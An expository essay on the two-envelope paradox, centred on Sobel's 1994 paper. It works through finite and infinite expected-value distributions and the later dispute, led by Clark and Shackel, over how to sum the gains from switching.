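# Sobel on the two-envelope paradox, and switching arguments with infinite expected value

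## The switching argument and the ideas needed to assess it

The two-envelope paradox, or exchange paradox, is a puzzle in probability theory and decision theory. One envelope holds twice as much money as another. You pick one at random and, before opening it, may swap it for the other. A short calculation appears to show that the other envelope is worth a quarter more than yours on average, so you should swap. But the same calculation would favour swapping whichever envelope you had picked, which is absurd. Hardly anyone defends the conclusion, but writers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. The answer that works for ordinary sums of money also fails for certain distributions with an infinite average, on which switching looks favourable whatever amount your envelope holds. Jordan Howard Sobel's paper "Two Envelopes", published in *Theory and Decision* in 1994, covers both bounded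 and unbounded amounts.

The puzzle began with the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik, who imagined two men who each claim to have the finer necktie and agree that the winner must give his to the loser. Each reasons that he may lose his own tie but may also win a better one, so the bet favours him. Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, traces the puzzle to a French book of 1930; the English version, *Mathematical Recreations*, came out in 1942. Kraitchik also described a version with purses, in which whoever carries more pennies gives them all to the other player, and argued from symmetry that the game favours neither. J. E. Littlewood published a related problem with an infinite pack of cards in 1953. Martin Gardner, a popular writer on mathematical puzzles, discussed Kraitchik's game in *Aha! Gotcha* (1982). He complained that Kraitchik had not explained what was wrong with the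 players' reasoning, and admitted that he had no simple explanation either. The envelope version appeared in the late 1980s in work by the statistician Sandy Zabell, who coined the name "exchange paradox", and the economist Barry Nalebuff, who set the problem in a puzzle column in 1988. Readers sent in so many answers that Nalebuff devoted a column to them the next year, *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*. By 1992, Christensen and Utts had published a paper on the puzzle in a statistics journal, and Cargile had published one in a philosophy journal.

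### The argument, and why it must be wrong

Someone puts a sum of money in one envelope and twice that sum in another, seals both and shuffles them. You take one. Before you look inside, you may exchange it for the other at no cost. This is the closed version of the problem; in the open version you look in your envelope first and then decide. Write A for the amount in the envelope you hold and B for the amount in the other one. Assume too that your utility, the measure of how much an outcome is worth to you, is proportional to money, so that 200 is worth exactly twice as much to you as 100. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, and Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, set out the case for switching in slightly different steps, but the core is the same in both:

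1. Let x be the amount in your envelope.
2. The other envelope then holds either 2x or x/2.
3. Because you picked at random, each of these has probability 1/2.
4. The expected value of keeping your envelope is x.
5. The expected value of the other envelope is 1/2 × 2x + 1/2 × x/2 = 1.25x.
6. Since 1.25x is more than x, you should switch.

Something is clearly wrong with this argument, even before you find the mistake. Because the envelopes were shuffled, whatever you know about A you also know about B, and you have learned nothing since you picked. Merely choosing an envelope cannot give you a reason to prefer the other one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* points out. Suppose you switch anyway, and call the contents of your new, unopened envelope y. The one you gave up holds 2y or y/2, so by the same steps it has an expected value of 1.25y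 and you should switch back, and so on without end. Gill's twelve-step version of the argument ends with a chooser who swaps indefinitely, when it would plainly be more sensible to open either envelope.

Even before you swap, the same facts support both switching and sticking. If y is the amount in the other envelope, yours holds 2y or y/2 with equal probability, so its expected value is 1.25y and you should stick. Nalebuff illustrated the conflict with two people, Ali and Baba, who each hold an envelope and each calculate that a trade would bring an expected gain of 25 per cent. The trade leaves the total unchanged, so it cannot make both of them richer.

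Some reasoning of this form is correct, however. In one version of Nalebuff's puzzle, the envelopes are not shuffled. You put a sum in Ali's envelope, toss a fair coin, and put double that sum in Baba's envelope on heads and half on tails. If Ali knows this and finds 10, then Baba has 5 or 20 with equal probability, which averages 12.50, so Ali gains on average by trading. The coin toss is independent of the amount in Ali's envelope, so the same reasoning holds for any amount Ali finds. It need not hold for Baba, whose envelope you filled second. The arithmetic of step 5 is therefore correct in some settings. Gill stresses that proving that switching is pointless does not solve the puzzle, since the task is to explain what is wrong with the argument for switching. Ackermans adds that a good explanation should also make clear why similar arguments succeed.

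### Expected value and the simplest mistake

The expected value of an uncertain quantity X, or E(X) for short, is a weighted average. Multiply each possible value by its probability and add up the results:

E(X) = Σ x · P(X = x),

where P(X = x) is the probability that X is x, and the sum runs over all the possible values. A conditional expected value is the same kind of average, but with the probabilities that hold on some supposition. Thus E(B|A=x) is the expected value of B on the supposition that A is x.

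In an example from Ackermans, you know that the amounts are 50 and 100, and you are equally likely to hold either. So E(A) = 1/2 × 50 + 1/2 × 100 = 75. Your envelope cannot contain 75, so this figure reflects your uncertainty about the contents rather than a guess at them. By symmetry, E(B) is also 75. If A is 50, then B must be 100, so E(B|A=50) = 100. Similarly, E(B|A=100) = 50. Weighting these two values by the probabilities of the two cases gives 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 50 = 75, which is E(B) again. The more careful forms of the switching argument rely on this standard rule of probability, that the conditional expected values average out to the overall one.

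The example shows the error in the crudest form of the argument. In step 1, x is the amount in your envelope, which is either 50 or 100. In step 4, x is the expected value of your envelope, which is 75, so x can't be the same number in both steps. If you treat it as the same anyway, step 5 gives the other envelope an expected value of 62.50 when you hold 50 and 125 when you hold 100, and both figures are wrong. Ackermans calls this the naive argument and attributes the error to equivocation between an actual value and an expected one.

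Gill finds a further equivocation in step 5. The term 2x applies when you hold the smaller amount, and x/2 applies when you hold the larger, so you should expect less in your envelope in the first case than in the second. If the amounts are 50 and 100, x must be 50 in the first term and 100 in the second. The sum is then 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 50 = 75, and switching has no advantage.

With only 50 and 100 possible, x cannot equal E(A), but it could if more than one pair of amounts were possible. Let M be the smaller of the two amounts, and suppose for simplicity that M is always a power of 2. Let p_n be the probability that A = 2^n and B = 2^(n+1), the case where you hold the smaller amount of that pair. Shuffling makes the reverse case equally probable, so A = 2^(n+1) and B = 2^n also has probability p_n, and M = 2^n has probability 2p_n. You can hold 2^n as the larger amount of one pair or as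 the smaller amount of the next pair up, so P(A = 2^n) = p_(n−1) + p_n, except at the lowest possible amount, where it is just p_n. Since you are equally likely to hold M or 2M whatever M is, E(A) = E(B) = 1.5 × E(M).

Now let the envelopes hold 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, and 2 and 4 with probability 1/3. Then p_0 is 1/3 and p_1 is 1/6. You hold 1 with probability 1/3, 2 with probability 1/2 and 4 with probability 1/6, so E(A) = 1/3 + 1 + 2/3 = 2. If your envelope contains 2, step 4 happens to be true. But E(B) is also 2, not the 2.5 that step 5 gives. Ackermans proves that step 5 fails whenever step 4 holds, because A and B have the same distribution, so if E(A) equals x, E(B) does too.

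A defender of the argument will probably reply that x is a hypothetical amount, and that the argument supposes A to be x, for any x. Step 4 is then harmless, because your envelope is certainly worth x on that supposition, and step 5 becomes the claim that E(B|A=x) = 1.25x. If that were true for every x, you would seem to have a reason to switch without looking, since you would know in advance that any amount you might find would lead you to switch. Gill reports that probabilists tend to read the argument this way, while philosophers more often read it as an attempt to calculate E(B), and thinks that the wording cannot settle which its author meant. That seems right, and it means that showing what is wrong with one reading does not refute the other.

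On the conditional reading, step 3 is the doubtful step. Random choice makes it equally probable overall that you hold the smaller or the larger amount, but the argument requires the two to be equally probable given that A is x, for each possible x. The last example satisfies only the first, weaker condition. There, the probability that you hold the smaller amount is p_1/(p_0 + p_1), or 1/3, if A is 2, and zero if A is 4.

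### Infinite expected value

In all of these examples E(A) is a finite number. It need not be, even if every amount that an envelope can hold is finite. The usual illustration is a gambling game, the subject of *The St. Petersburg Paradox* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the game pays 2^n: 2 for heads on the first toss, which has probability 1/2, then 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible n adds 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 to the expected value, which is therefore

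1 + 1 + 1 + …

The partial sums of an infinite series are the totals of its first k terms, and the sum of the series is their limit, if they have one. Here the first k terms add up to k, which grows without bound, so the expected value is infinite.

Every prize in the game is finite. A player wins 4 or less three times in four, and 1,000 or more about once in five hundred games. Yet someone who goes by expected value alone should pay any finite fee for a single turn. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713, with a die in place of the coin. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer restated it with coin tosses and suggested a solution based on the idea that extra money matters less to people the more they already have. Daniel Bernoulli published a very similar idea in 1738 in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which gave the paradox its name.

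Cramér's suggestion resolves the game with money prizes, but not the version decision theorists now discuss, in which the prizes are worth 2^n in utility. Similarly, if utility is proportional to the amount in the envelopes, you can no longer appeal to the diminishing value of money. Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offered such a game would be a liar, since no bank is indefinitely large. But Hájek and Smithson observe that if you give the offer any chance of being genuine, its expected value is infinite. You can refuse to consider idealised cases, but that sets the puzzle aside without identifying an error in the reasoning.

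The game always pays less than its expected value, which bears directly on the envelopes. This cannot happen when the expected value is finite, because the outcomes cannot all be below their average.

If a St. Petersburg game fixes the smaller amount, then M = 2^n with probability 1/2^n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so p_n = 1/2^(n+1). E(M), E(A) and E(B) are all infinite. Taken as claims about overall expected values, the two parallel arguments, one starting from your envelope and the other from its partner, give E(B) = 1.25 × E(A) and E(A) = 1.25 × E(B). Together these imply that E(A) is 1.5625 times itself, which is impossible for a positive finite number but true of infinity, so the contradiction disappears. But the argument no longer supports switching, because step 6 depends on a difference between the expected values, and 1.25 times infinity is no more than infinity.

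Subtraction does not help either, because the expected gain from switching, E(B − A), does not exist. For each n, switching gains you 2^n with probability p_n and loses you 2^n with the same probability. For a quantity that can be negative, the standard definition of expected value, which Ackermans gives in full, totals the positive and negative parts separately and subtracts the second total from the first. Here each n adds 2^n × 1/2^(n+1) = 1/2 to both the gains and the losses, so both totals are infinite, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. If the expected amounts were finite, E(B − A) would be zero.

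## Sobel's 1994 paper and the answer when the expected amount is finite

On the conditional reading, the switching argument requires that the other envelope be equally likely to hold half or double your amount, whatever that amount is. Whether this is true depends on how the envelopes were filled, which the usual statement of the puzzle doesn't specify. Sobel (1994) specifies it in the opening passage of *Two envelopes*, which Tyler (2014) quotes in *The Two-envelope Problem*. A random sum goes into the first envelope, and a fair coin toss determines whether the second gets half or twice that sum. You then receive one of the two, chosen at random. Sobel supposes that you are a "risk-neutral money seeker", so your utility is proportional to money, and asks which envelope you prefer, or whether you are indifferent. This is the closed version of the question. In the open version, he supposes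 that you have opened your envelope and asks again.

The two questions can have different answers. Sobel's procedure adds a shuffle to the coin toss that Nalebuff used for Ali and Baba. Suppose the first sum is always 4, and you know this. The second envelope holds 2 or 8, so you end up with 4 half the time, and with 2 or 8 a quarter of the time each. If you find 4, the other envelope is worth 5 on average, so step 5 of the switching argument is right and you should switch, for an average gain of 1. If you find 2, switching gains you 2, and if you find 8, it costs you 4. Weighted by their probabilities, these gains and losses add up to 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0, so you have no reason to switch before you look.

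In this game M is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and a host could produce the same game by picking M first and then doubling it. Tyler compares several such procedures and argues that a player who has looked inside needs to know which one the host used. Under Sobel's procedure, a player who finds x must allow for a first sum of x/2, x or 2x. If the host always puts double the first sum in the second envelope, only x/2 and x are possible. But once the player knows the probability of each value of M, the order in which the host filled the envelopes makes no further difference. Clark and Shackel (2000), in *The Two-envelope Paradox*, work with M throughout. They describe their results for finite expected amounts as already established in the literature, so these results are not peculiar to Sobel.

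### Bounded amounts

Let M be 1, 2, 4 or 8 with equal probability. Each p_n is then 1/8, and your envelope can hold 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16.

| Amount you hold (A) | Probability | Possible values of B | Average gain from switching | Gain × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 2 | +1 | +1/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 or 4 | +0.5 | +1/8 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2 or 8 | +1 | +1/4 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 4 or 16 | +2 | +1/2 |
| 16 | 1/8 | 8 | −8 | −1 |

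At 2, 4 and 8 the argument is correct, and the other envelope is worth a quarter more than yours on average. Switching is favourable seven times in eight. One time in eight you hold 16 and lose 8 by switching, which cancels all the gains, so switching gains nothing on average in the closed version. In the open version the best rule is to switch unless you find 16, which raises the expected value of the game by 1, from 5.625 to 6.625.

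The cancellation does not depend on the four values of M being equally probable. Suppose you hold 2^n, and this is neither the lowest nor the highest possible amount. It is the smaller of the two with probability p_n, in which case switching gains you 2^n. It is the larger with probability p_(n−1), in which case switching loses you 2^(n−1). The weighted gain at that amount is therefore

2^n p_n − 2^(n−1) p_(n−1).

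At the lowest amount, 1, there is only the gain p_0. If 2^k is the largest possible value of M, then at the highest amount, 2^(k+1), there is only a loss of 2^k p_k. Adding everything up gives

p_0 + (2p_1 − p_0) + (4p_2 − 2p_1) + … + (2^k p_k − 2^(k−1) p_(k−1)) − 2^k p_k = 0.

Each gain at one amount is cancelled by a loss at the next amount up. Clark and Shackel also calculate the gain from sticking given each value of B, the other envelope's amount, and again get zero. So if there is a largest possible amount, neither the argument for switching nor the parallel argument for sticking works.

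### Why the chances are not even

The shuffle determines only which envelope of a pair you get. For step 3 to hold when you find 4, the other envelope must be as likely to hold 8 as 2, so the pairs (4, 8) and (2, 4) must be equally probable. Only the process that chose the amounts could make them so.

Step 3 can hold at every amount only if there are infinitely many pairs, all with the same probability. With finitely many pairs, the highest amount would be an exception. But no distribution gives infinitely many pairs the same probability. If each p_n were zero, the total would be zero. If each were one in a million, the first 500,001 pairs would have a total probability above 1, and any other positive value would also eventually push the total above 1. Statisticians call a uniform spread of this kind an improper distribution, because its total is not 1.

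Gill proves a more general result, which does not assume that the amounts are powers of 2. If E(A) is finite, then in the cases where you hold the larger amount, your envelope contains more on average than the other one. By symmetry, the other envelope's average in those cases equals your own average when you hold the smaller amount. So you have more on average when your amount is the larger, and the amount you hold is therefore not independent of whether it is the larger. If E(A) is infinite, the same proof works once each amount is replaced with a bounded function of it that preserves the order, such as its arctangent. Step 3 is thus false for at least some amounts on any genuine probability distribution.

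A defender of the switching argument might claim only that half and double are equally likely for nearly every amount you could hold. Someone who knows almost nothing about the amounts involved might reasonably regard every power of 2 over a very wide range as equally probable. Let M take any of the 20 values from 1 to 524,288 with equal probability. There is then a 95 per cent chance that you hold an amount for which half and double are equally likely. The expected gain from switching is still zero, because one time in forty you hold 1,048,576 and lose 524,288 by switching. However wide the range, the rare loss from switching away from the largest amount is big enough to cancel the expected gains from all the smaller ones.

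A larger gap in this diagnosis is that switching can be favourable without even chances. If q is the probability that the other envelope holds double, switching is worth q × x − (1 − q) × x/2 on average, which is positive whenever q is more than 1/3. Proving that q cannot be 1/2 for every x therefore does not rule out that it is, say, 0.4 for every x.

### The other papers of 1994

Frank Jackson, Peter Menzies and Graham Oppy also took up the puzzle in 1994, in a three-page paper in *Analysis*. According to Chalmers's *The Two-Envelope Paradox* (1994), they pointed out that the chances at each amount depend on the underlying distribution, and that the world's limited supply of money keeps every real distribution bounded. That is a good answer for anyone who actually receives such an offer, but the paradox is also a puzzle about probability, and a limited supply of money does not explain what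 is wrong with the mathematics. Rawling's "A note on the two envelopes problem" appeared directly after Sobel's paper in *Theory and Decision* (volume 36, issue 1, 1994), and Tyler cites it for the view that it does not matter whether the supply of money is infinite.

Some of these writers also considered using unusual mathematics to keep the uniform distribution. Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, notes that both Sobel and Rawling mention non-standard ways of representing it. Jackson, Menzies and Oppy raise the possibility of infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Chalmers replies that these do not help. If we divide the possible amounts into intervals of equal length, each with the same infinitesimal probability, and then remove every second interval, we are left with an infinite series of the same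 terms. Its total should therefore be unchanged, yet it should also be halved. Only zero and infinity equal half of themselves, and neither can be the total of a probability distribution. Chalmers assumes that infinitely many infinitesimals can be added like the terms of an ordinary series, which a defender of non-standard probabilities need not accept. Norton thinks it far simpler to change the puzzle slightly so that ordinary probabilities are enough, and later writers have mostly done this.

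Castell and Batens, whose paper was printed directly after Jackson, Menzies and Oppy's, dealt with the infinite case. They recognised that appealing to the money supply was not enough and that no uniform distribution over all amounts exists. They offered a proof that the paradoxical reasoning can arise only on an improper distribution. If correct, the proof would have settled the matter.

Chalmers found a mistake in the proof for amounts that can take any value, not just powers of 2. Suppose M is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1,000, and you find about 100, say between 99 and 101. Either M is in that range and the other envelope holds about 200, or M is between 49.5 and 50.5 and the other envelope holds about 50. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the other envelope is twice as likely to hold 200 as 50. Castell and Batens had missed this factor of two, so they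 underestimated the chance of a gain. For the other envelope to be equally likely to hold double or half, the probability density of M must halve each time the amount doubles.

The conclusion of the proof was false as well. Chalmers described genuine distributions on which switching is favourable at every amount, and so did Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*. Chalmers therefore distinguished instead between distributions with a finite expected amount and those with an infinite one. The draft went unpublished, partly because Chalmers came to think that it resolved only the numerical side of the paradox. Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, offers a corrective on the rest, but the result for finite expected amounts still stands.

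### Unbounded amounts with a finite average

An envelope can have a finite expected value even when there is no limit to what it may hold, if large amounts are improbable enough. In an example from Clark and Shackel, M is 1 with probability 1/2, and 2^n with probability (1/3)^n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities sum to 1, because 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. The expected value of M is 1/2 + 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2.5, so E(A) is 3.75.

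There is no highest amount here, and therefore no amount at which you are certain to lose. Switching is still unfavourable at most of the possible amounts. If you hold 1, which has probability 1/4, you gain 1 by switching. If you hold 2, which has probability 5/12, the other envelope is worth 2.20 on average, so the gain is 0.20. These contribute 1/4 and 1/12 to the expected gain, or 1/3 together. But if you hold 4 or more, yours is the smaller amount only one time in four, and switching costs you an eighth of what you have on average. The weighted losses at 4, 8, 16 and so on are

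1/9 + 2/27 + 4/81 + …,

and they add up to 1/3. In the bounded example a single large loss at the top offset the gains, whereas here infinitely many shrinking losses do so.

The same cancellation happens for every distribution with a finite expected amount. When there is no highest amount, the final loss in the sum for the bounded case drops out. The weighted gains at all amounts from 1 up to 2^k then add up to 2^k p_k, because everything else cancels. In Clark and Shackel's example these partial sums are 1/4, 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, approaching zero. The same happens whenever E(A) is finite, because E(M) is then finite too. E(M) is twice the sum of the terms 2^n p_n, and an infinite series can have a finite sum only if its terms tend to zero. Those terms are also the partial sums of the expected gain, so the expected gain is zero. Chalmers proves the same result for amounts that can take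 any positive value.

It follows that if E(A) is finite, switching cannot be favourable at every amount, because a series of positive gains could not add up to zero. The argument about even chances had not ruled this out. In these cases, the premise that the other envelope is worth more whatever yours contains is false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* gives the same diagnosis. The connection with infinite expected value also follows directly from the probabilities. Switching is favourable at 2^n only if p_n is more than half of p_(n−1). If that holds at every amount, then 2^n p_n increases with n instead of tending to zero, so E(M) and E(A) are infinite.

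If a St. Petersburg game determines M, each p_n is exactly half the one before, which is the borderline case. If you hold 4 or more, switching neither gains nor loses on average. You hold 2, the lowest possible amount, with probability 1/4, and switching then always gains 2. Added up amount by amount, the expected gain from switching is therefore 1/2, even though the two envelopes are symmetrical.

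## Distributions that favour switching at every amount, and the dispute over adding up the gains

If the probabilities of the amounts fall a little more slowly than in the St. Petersburg case, switching becomes favourable at every amount. The best-known distribution of this kind is Broome's, on which M is 2^n with probability

(1/3) × (2/3)^n, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The first three probabilities are 1/3, 2/9 and 4/27, and the full series adds up to 1. A host could use a coin that lands tails two times in three, starting with 1 and doubling it for every tails before the first heads. Ackermans describes a nearly identical procedure.

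### The condition for a gain at every amount

Shuffling gives p_n = (1/6) × (2/3)^n, so each p_n is two thirds of the one before. Suppose you hold x, where x = 2^n is more than 1. The chance that x is the smaller amount and the chance that it is the larger are in the ratio p_n to p_(n−1), or 2 to 3. The other envelope therefore holds 2x with probability 2/5 and x/2 with probability 3/5, and

E(B|A=x) = 2/5 × 2x + 3/5 × x/2 = 0.8x + 0.3x = 1.1x.

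If you hold more than 1, you are more likely to lose than to gain by switching, but the other envelope still holds 10 per cent more than yours on average. If you hold 1, the other envelope certainly holds 2. The expected value of M is 1/3 × (1 + 4/3 + 16/9 + …). These terms grow, so E(M) is infinite, and so is E(A).

In general, the weighted gain at 2^n is positive exactly when

p_n > 1/2 × p_(n−1).

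The probabilities must shrink quickly enough to have a finite total, but each must be more than half of the last. Ackermans proves the corresponding result for any whole-number amounts, not only powers of 2. (The printed text of Clark and Shackel's paper has the indices the wrong way round, as p_n > 1/2 × p_(n+1). Their own example with a finite average meets that requirement too, although switching is unfavourable there at most amounts.)

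Norton studies the distributions on which each p_n is a fixed fraction k of the one before, with k between 1/2 and 1. At any amount x above 1, switching gains x × (2k − 1)/(2k + 2) on average. This gain is close to zero when k is just above 1/2, and approaches 25 per cent of x, as in the original argument, when k approaches 1. Broome's distribution has k = 2/3. It may not have been the first in print, since Norton thinks Linzer used the same one in 1994 and Nalebuff proposed another member of the family in 1989.

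Broome also gave an example in which M can be any positive number s, with probability density 1/(s + 1)^2. Tyler works out the average gain from switching when you find x, which is

(2x^2 + 3x)/(3x^2 + 8x + 6).

The expected gain from switching is positive for every x but never reaches 2/3. It is about 0.66 if you find 100, whereas on the discrete distribution the gain keeps growing in proportion to x. The continuous example has no lowest amount, so the paradox does not depend on there being one amount at which you are certain to gain.

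Clark and Shackel cite Broome for the result that a finite E(A) rules out the paradox. Broome connected the remaining cases with the St. Petersburg game and concluded that nobody had yet solved the paradox satisfactorily.

### Norton on a sum that does not exist

Since switching is favourable at each amount, it is natural to add up the gains and expect a positive total. Norton accepts that there is a gain at each amount, and also that the symmetry of the game rules out any systematic advantage from swapping. The mistake, on this account, is the adding up. If we list every possible outcome separately, the expected gain from switching is

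p_0 − p_0 + 2p_1 − 2p_1 + 4p_2 − 4p_2 + …,

which for Broome's distribution is

1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + 8/27 − 8/27 + …

The terms get larger, so the partial sums do not converge and the series has no sum. But grouping the terms can make it appear to have one. If you group the outcomes by the amount you hold, every group has a positive sum and the total is infinite. If you group them by the amount in the other envelope, the total is minus infinity. If you pair each gain with the equal loss, the total is zero. Norton compares this to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to equal 0 or 1 depending on where the brackets go, and regards all three totals, including zero, as illusions.

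Averages over repeated games behave the same way. On Broome's distribution, if you switch in all the games in which you hold 16, you gain 1.60 per game in the long run. You also gain on average by switching at every other amount, and every game involves holding one of these amounts. Yet the average over all games does not settle on any value. Norton proves that, for any limit you name, the average gain or loss is more likely than not to exceed it after enough games. Occasionally, a very improbable game involves an amount so large that it outweighs all the earlier gains and losses.

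Norton can conclude without a sum that swapping sealed envelopes is pointless. The swap leaves the probability of each amount unchanged, so any measure of its desirability that depends on those probabilities must rate it equally for both players, and what one gains the other loses. You can gain an advantage only by making the game asymmetrical, for instance by cancelling every game in which your envelope holds more than 512. The other player would then have 1,024 only when you have 512, and swapping would be bad for them.

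Doubling isn't essential either. In another of Norton's examples, a casino and a player each draw marbles from an urn that starts with one white and one black. Each time they draw a black marble, they put it back and add another black one. They stop when they draw the white one. Each side's score is the number of draws it made, and a score of n has probability 1/(n(n + 1)). The lower scorer pays the other twice the square of the lower score. The player's expected gain is 1 if the casino has scored 1, 5/3 if it has scored 2, and positive for every other casino score, even though the rules treat the two sides identically. Norton also proves that in any symmetrical choice of this general form, if the payoffs cannot be negative, both options must have infinite expected value.

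### Clark and Shackel's finite gain

Someone suspicious of infinite totals might dismiss Broome's discrete example on the ground that the gains, added up amount by amount, come to infinity. Clark and Shackel therefore looked for a distribution on which they have an ordinary finite total. Theirs, which they owe to Robert Black, has 2p_0 = 1/6 and

2p_n = p_(n−1) + (1/4)^n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

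Each p_n is half the previous one plus a small extra, so switching is favourable at every amount. If you hold 4, for example, the other envelope is worth 4 4/9 on average. The first few p_n are 1/12, 1/6, 11/96 and 25/384. Multiplying each p_n by 2^n gives the sizes of the gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities: 1/12, 1/3, 11/24, 25/48, rising towards 7/12. Since these terms do not tend to zero, E(A) is infinite.

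| How you group the outcomes | Series for the expected gain | Partial sums | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the amount you hold (A) | 1/12 + (−1/12 + 1/3) + (−1/3 + 11/24) + … | 1/12, 1/3, 11/24, … | 7/12 |
| By the amount in the other envelope (B) | −1/12 + (1/12 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 11/24) + … | −1/12, −1/3, −11/24, … | −7/12 |
| By the total in both (A+B) | (1/12 − 1/12) + (1/3 − 1/3) + … | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
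| Not at all | 1/12 − 1/12 + 1/3 − 1/3 + … | 1/12, 0, 1/3, 0, … | none |

The 7/12 comes from a gain whose matching loss has not yet been counted. The first four groups in the top row cover every case in which you hold 1, 2, 4 or 8. They include the gain of 25/48 from holding 8 when the other envelope holds 16, but not the equally probable loss from holding 16 when the other holds 8. All the other gains and losses cancel, so the partial sum is 25/48. Each further group cancels the unmatched gain and leaves a new one at the next higher amount. If E(A) is finite, the unmatched gain shrinks to zero as groups are added, but here it approaches 7/12. Grouping by B leaves an unmatched loss in the same way.

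Whether the groupings agree thus depends on how 2^n p_n behaves as n grows. Clark and Shackel point out that 2^n p_n can tend to zero even if E(A) is infinite. For instance, if 2^n p_n is 1/(n + 1) for n of 1 or more, E(A) is infinite but all the groupings give zero. So an infinite expected amount is necessary for the paradox but not sufficient.

They call the cases with a finite positive limit "best paradoxical" and say that earlier writers had not discussed them as such. Broome's continuous example is one, with an average gain of about 0.35 when you group by A. They also think Broome was wrong to liken the puzzle to the St. Petersburg game, where the problem is that few people would pay a huge sum to play. The puzzle is much the same if you never keep an envelope's contents and only receive the gain or pay the loss from swapping. This version removes the distraction of an envelope with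 infinite expected value, but the gains and losses still have infinite totals when you add them up separately.

### Whether any grouping is correct

Clark and Shackel argue that only grouping by A+B is legitimate. For each possible pair of amounts, 2^n and 2^(n+1), you are equally likely to hold the smaller or the larger. Grouping by A+B keeps these two cases together in every partial sum used to define the total, while the other two groupings always leave one case without its partner. Those two groupings are also mirror images of each other, and since it cannot matter which envelope we call A, there is no reason to trust one more than the other.

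Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, found this unpersuasive. All parties agree that the complete series should contain a matching loss for every gain, but it does not follow that each partial sum must. Someone who favoured grouping by A would reject that requirement, because the dispute is about how to group the cases. And if we already find it obvious that symmetrical envelopes are equally good, we don't need a series to show it. They also objected that none of the three groupings is the expected utility of swapping as decision theory normally defines it. That would be E(B − A), a sum over single outcomes, which must converge absolutely, meaning that it still converges if you make every term positive. Otherwise its value depends on the order in which you list the outcomes. This sum does not converge absolutely, so standard theory does not rank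 switching against sticking.

Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, replied that ordinary convergence is enough, and that averaging conditional expected values is a standard technique in probability theory. Meacham and Weisberg seem to have the better case on convergence, since the order of the outcomes is not part of the choice you face. The disagreement does not affect this example, because the ungrouped series alternates between zero and ever larger positive values, so it has no sum on either definition.

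The reply also discusses a contrast case from the original paper. The host first draws the amount for your envelope, giving each amount the same probability as before. If yours holds 1, the host puts 2 in the other. If yours holds a larger amount 2^n, the host puts in half or double that amount, with probabilities in the ratio p_(n−1) to p_n. Clark and Shackel think that you should always swap in this game, for an average gain of 7/12. E(B − A) is undefined here too, so on Meacham and Weisberg's view decision theory would give no recommendation. Clark and Shackel believe that grouping by A gives the right answer because it reflects how the envelopes were filled.

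Clark and Shackel draw an analogy with Newcomb's problem, in which your choice is evidence of what a reliable predictor has already put in a box but cannot change the contents. Many decision theorists respond by restricting the use of such evidence to fit the causal structure of the situation. Clark and Shackel propose a similar restriction on how we group the outcomes.

The contrast case is weaker than it looks, however, because both procedures produce the same probabilities. In the contrast case you hold 2^n with probability p_(n−1) + p_n, and the other envelope then holds double with probability p_n/(p_(n−1) + p_n), so this outcome has probability p_n. The reverse outcome, with 2^(n+1) in your envelope and 2^n in the other, has probability (p_n + p_(n+1)) × p_n/(p_n + p_(n+1)), which is also p_n. The two envelopes are therefore equally likely to hold any given amount, as they are after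 a shuffle. If that symmetry makes swapping pointless in the standard case, it should here too.

Anyone who treats the two cases differently has to say that how the envelopes were filled matters independently of the probabilities and payoffs. Clark and Shackel say that causal structure must constrain standard decision theory, but they also deny that they have gone beyond that theory, and it is hard to see how both claims can be true.

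Ackermans objects to the search for a correct grouping. If E(B − A) is defined, it must be zero by symmetry. On any distribution that favours switching at every amount, it is undefined, and "there are zero ways to calculate an undefined quantity". The 7/12 is well defined, but it is the average of the gains you would calculate after looking in your envelope, not the expected gain of switching. This seems a better diagnosis than Clark and Shackel's, because it explains what the calculation measures and doesn't require a new rule about partial sums. But on its own it doesn't rank switching against sticking, so anyone who thinks you should be indifferent in the closed version still has to appeal directly to the symmetry, as Norton does.

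### After you look

In the open version, Clark and Shackel conclude that you should swap if you find 1, because you are certain to gain. If you find any other amount, they think you should ignore it and be indifferent between keeping and swapping, even though the other envelope is worth more on average given that amount.

They imagine thousands of games in which you pay a premium each time you swap. The premium is a quarter of your expected gain, or 1 if you find 1. In each game, someone else looks in the other envelope and has the same deal. You cannot both profit by always swapping, so that policy is likely to lose you money. They compare your position to predicting verdicts in criminal trials when you have heard only the defence. You might do better to ignore what you heard and rely on the fact that most defendants are found guilty.

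Meacham and Weisberg reply that a policy for all amounts is irrelevant once you know which amount you have. If you find 4, switching gains 4 with probability 11/27 and loses 2 with probability 16/27, for an average gain of 4/9. Because these are the only two outcomes, there is no infinite series to group, and standard decision theory clearly recommends switching.

Clark and Shackel answer that you are still choosing between policies. On their distribution, if switching is favourable at one amount above 1, it is favourable at all of them, so the average gain would have to be positive. Since they hold that the correctly calculated average is zero, leaving aside the case where you find 1, they infer that the gain at each amount must also be zero. But this inference relies on averaging the gains over the amounts you might hold, a method they reject for the closed version. It also contradicts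 the simple two-outcome calculation for 4. They doubt that a distribution with gains at some amounts and losses at others could apply to the puzzle, but their own example with a finite average is such a distribution, since switching is favourable only at 1 and 2.

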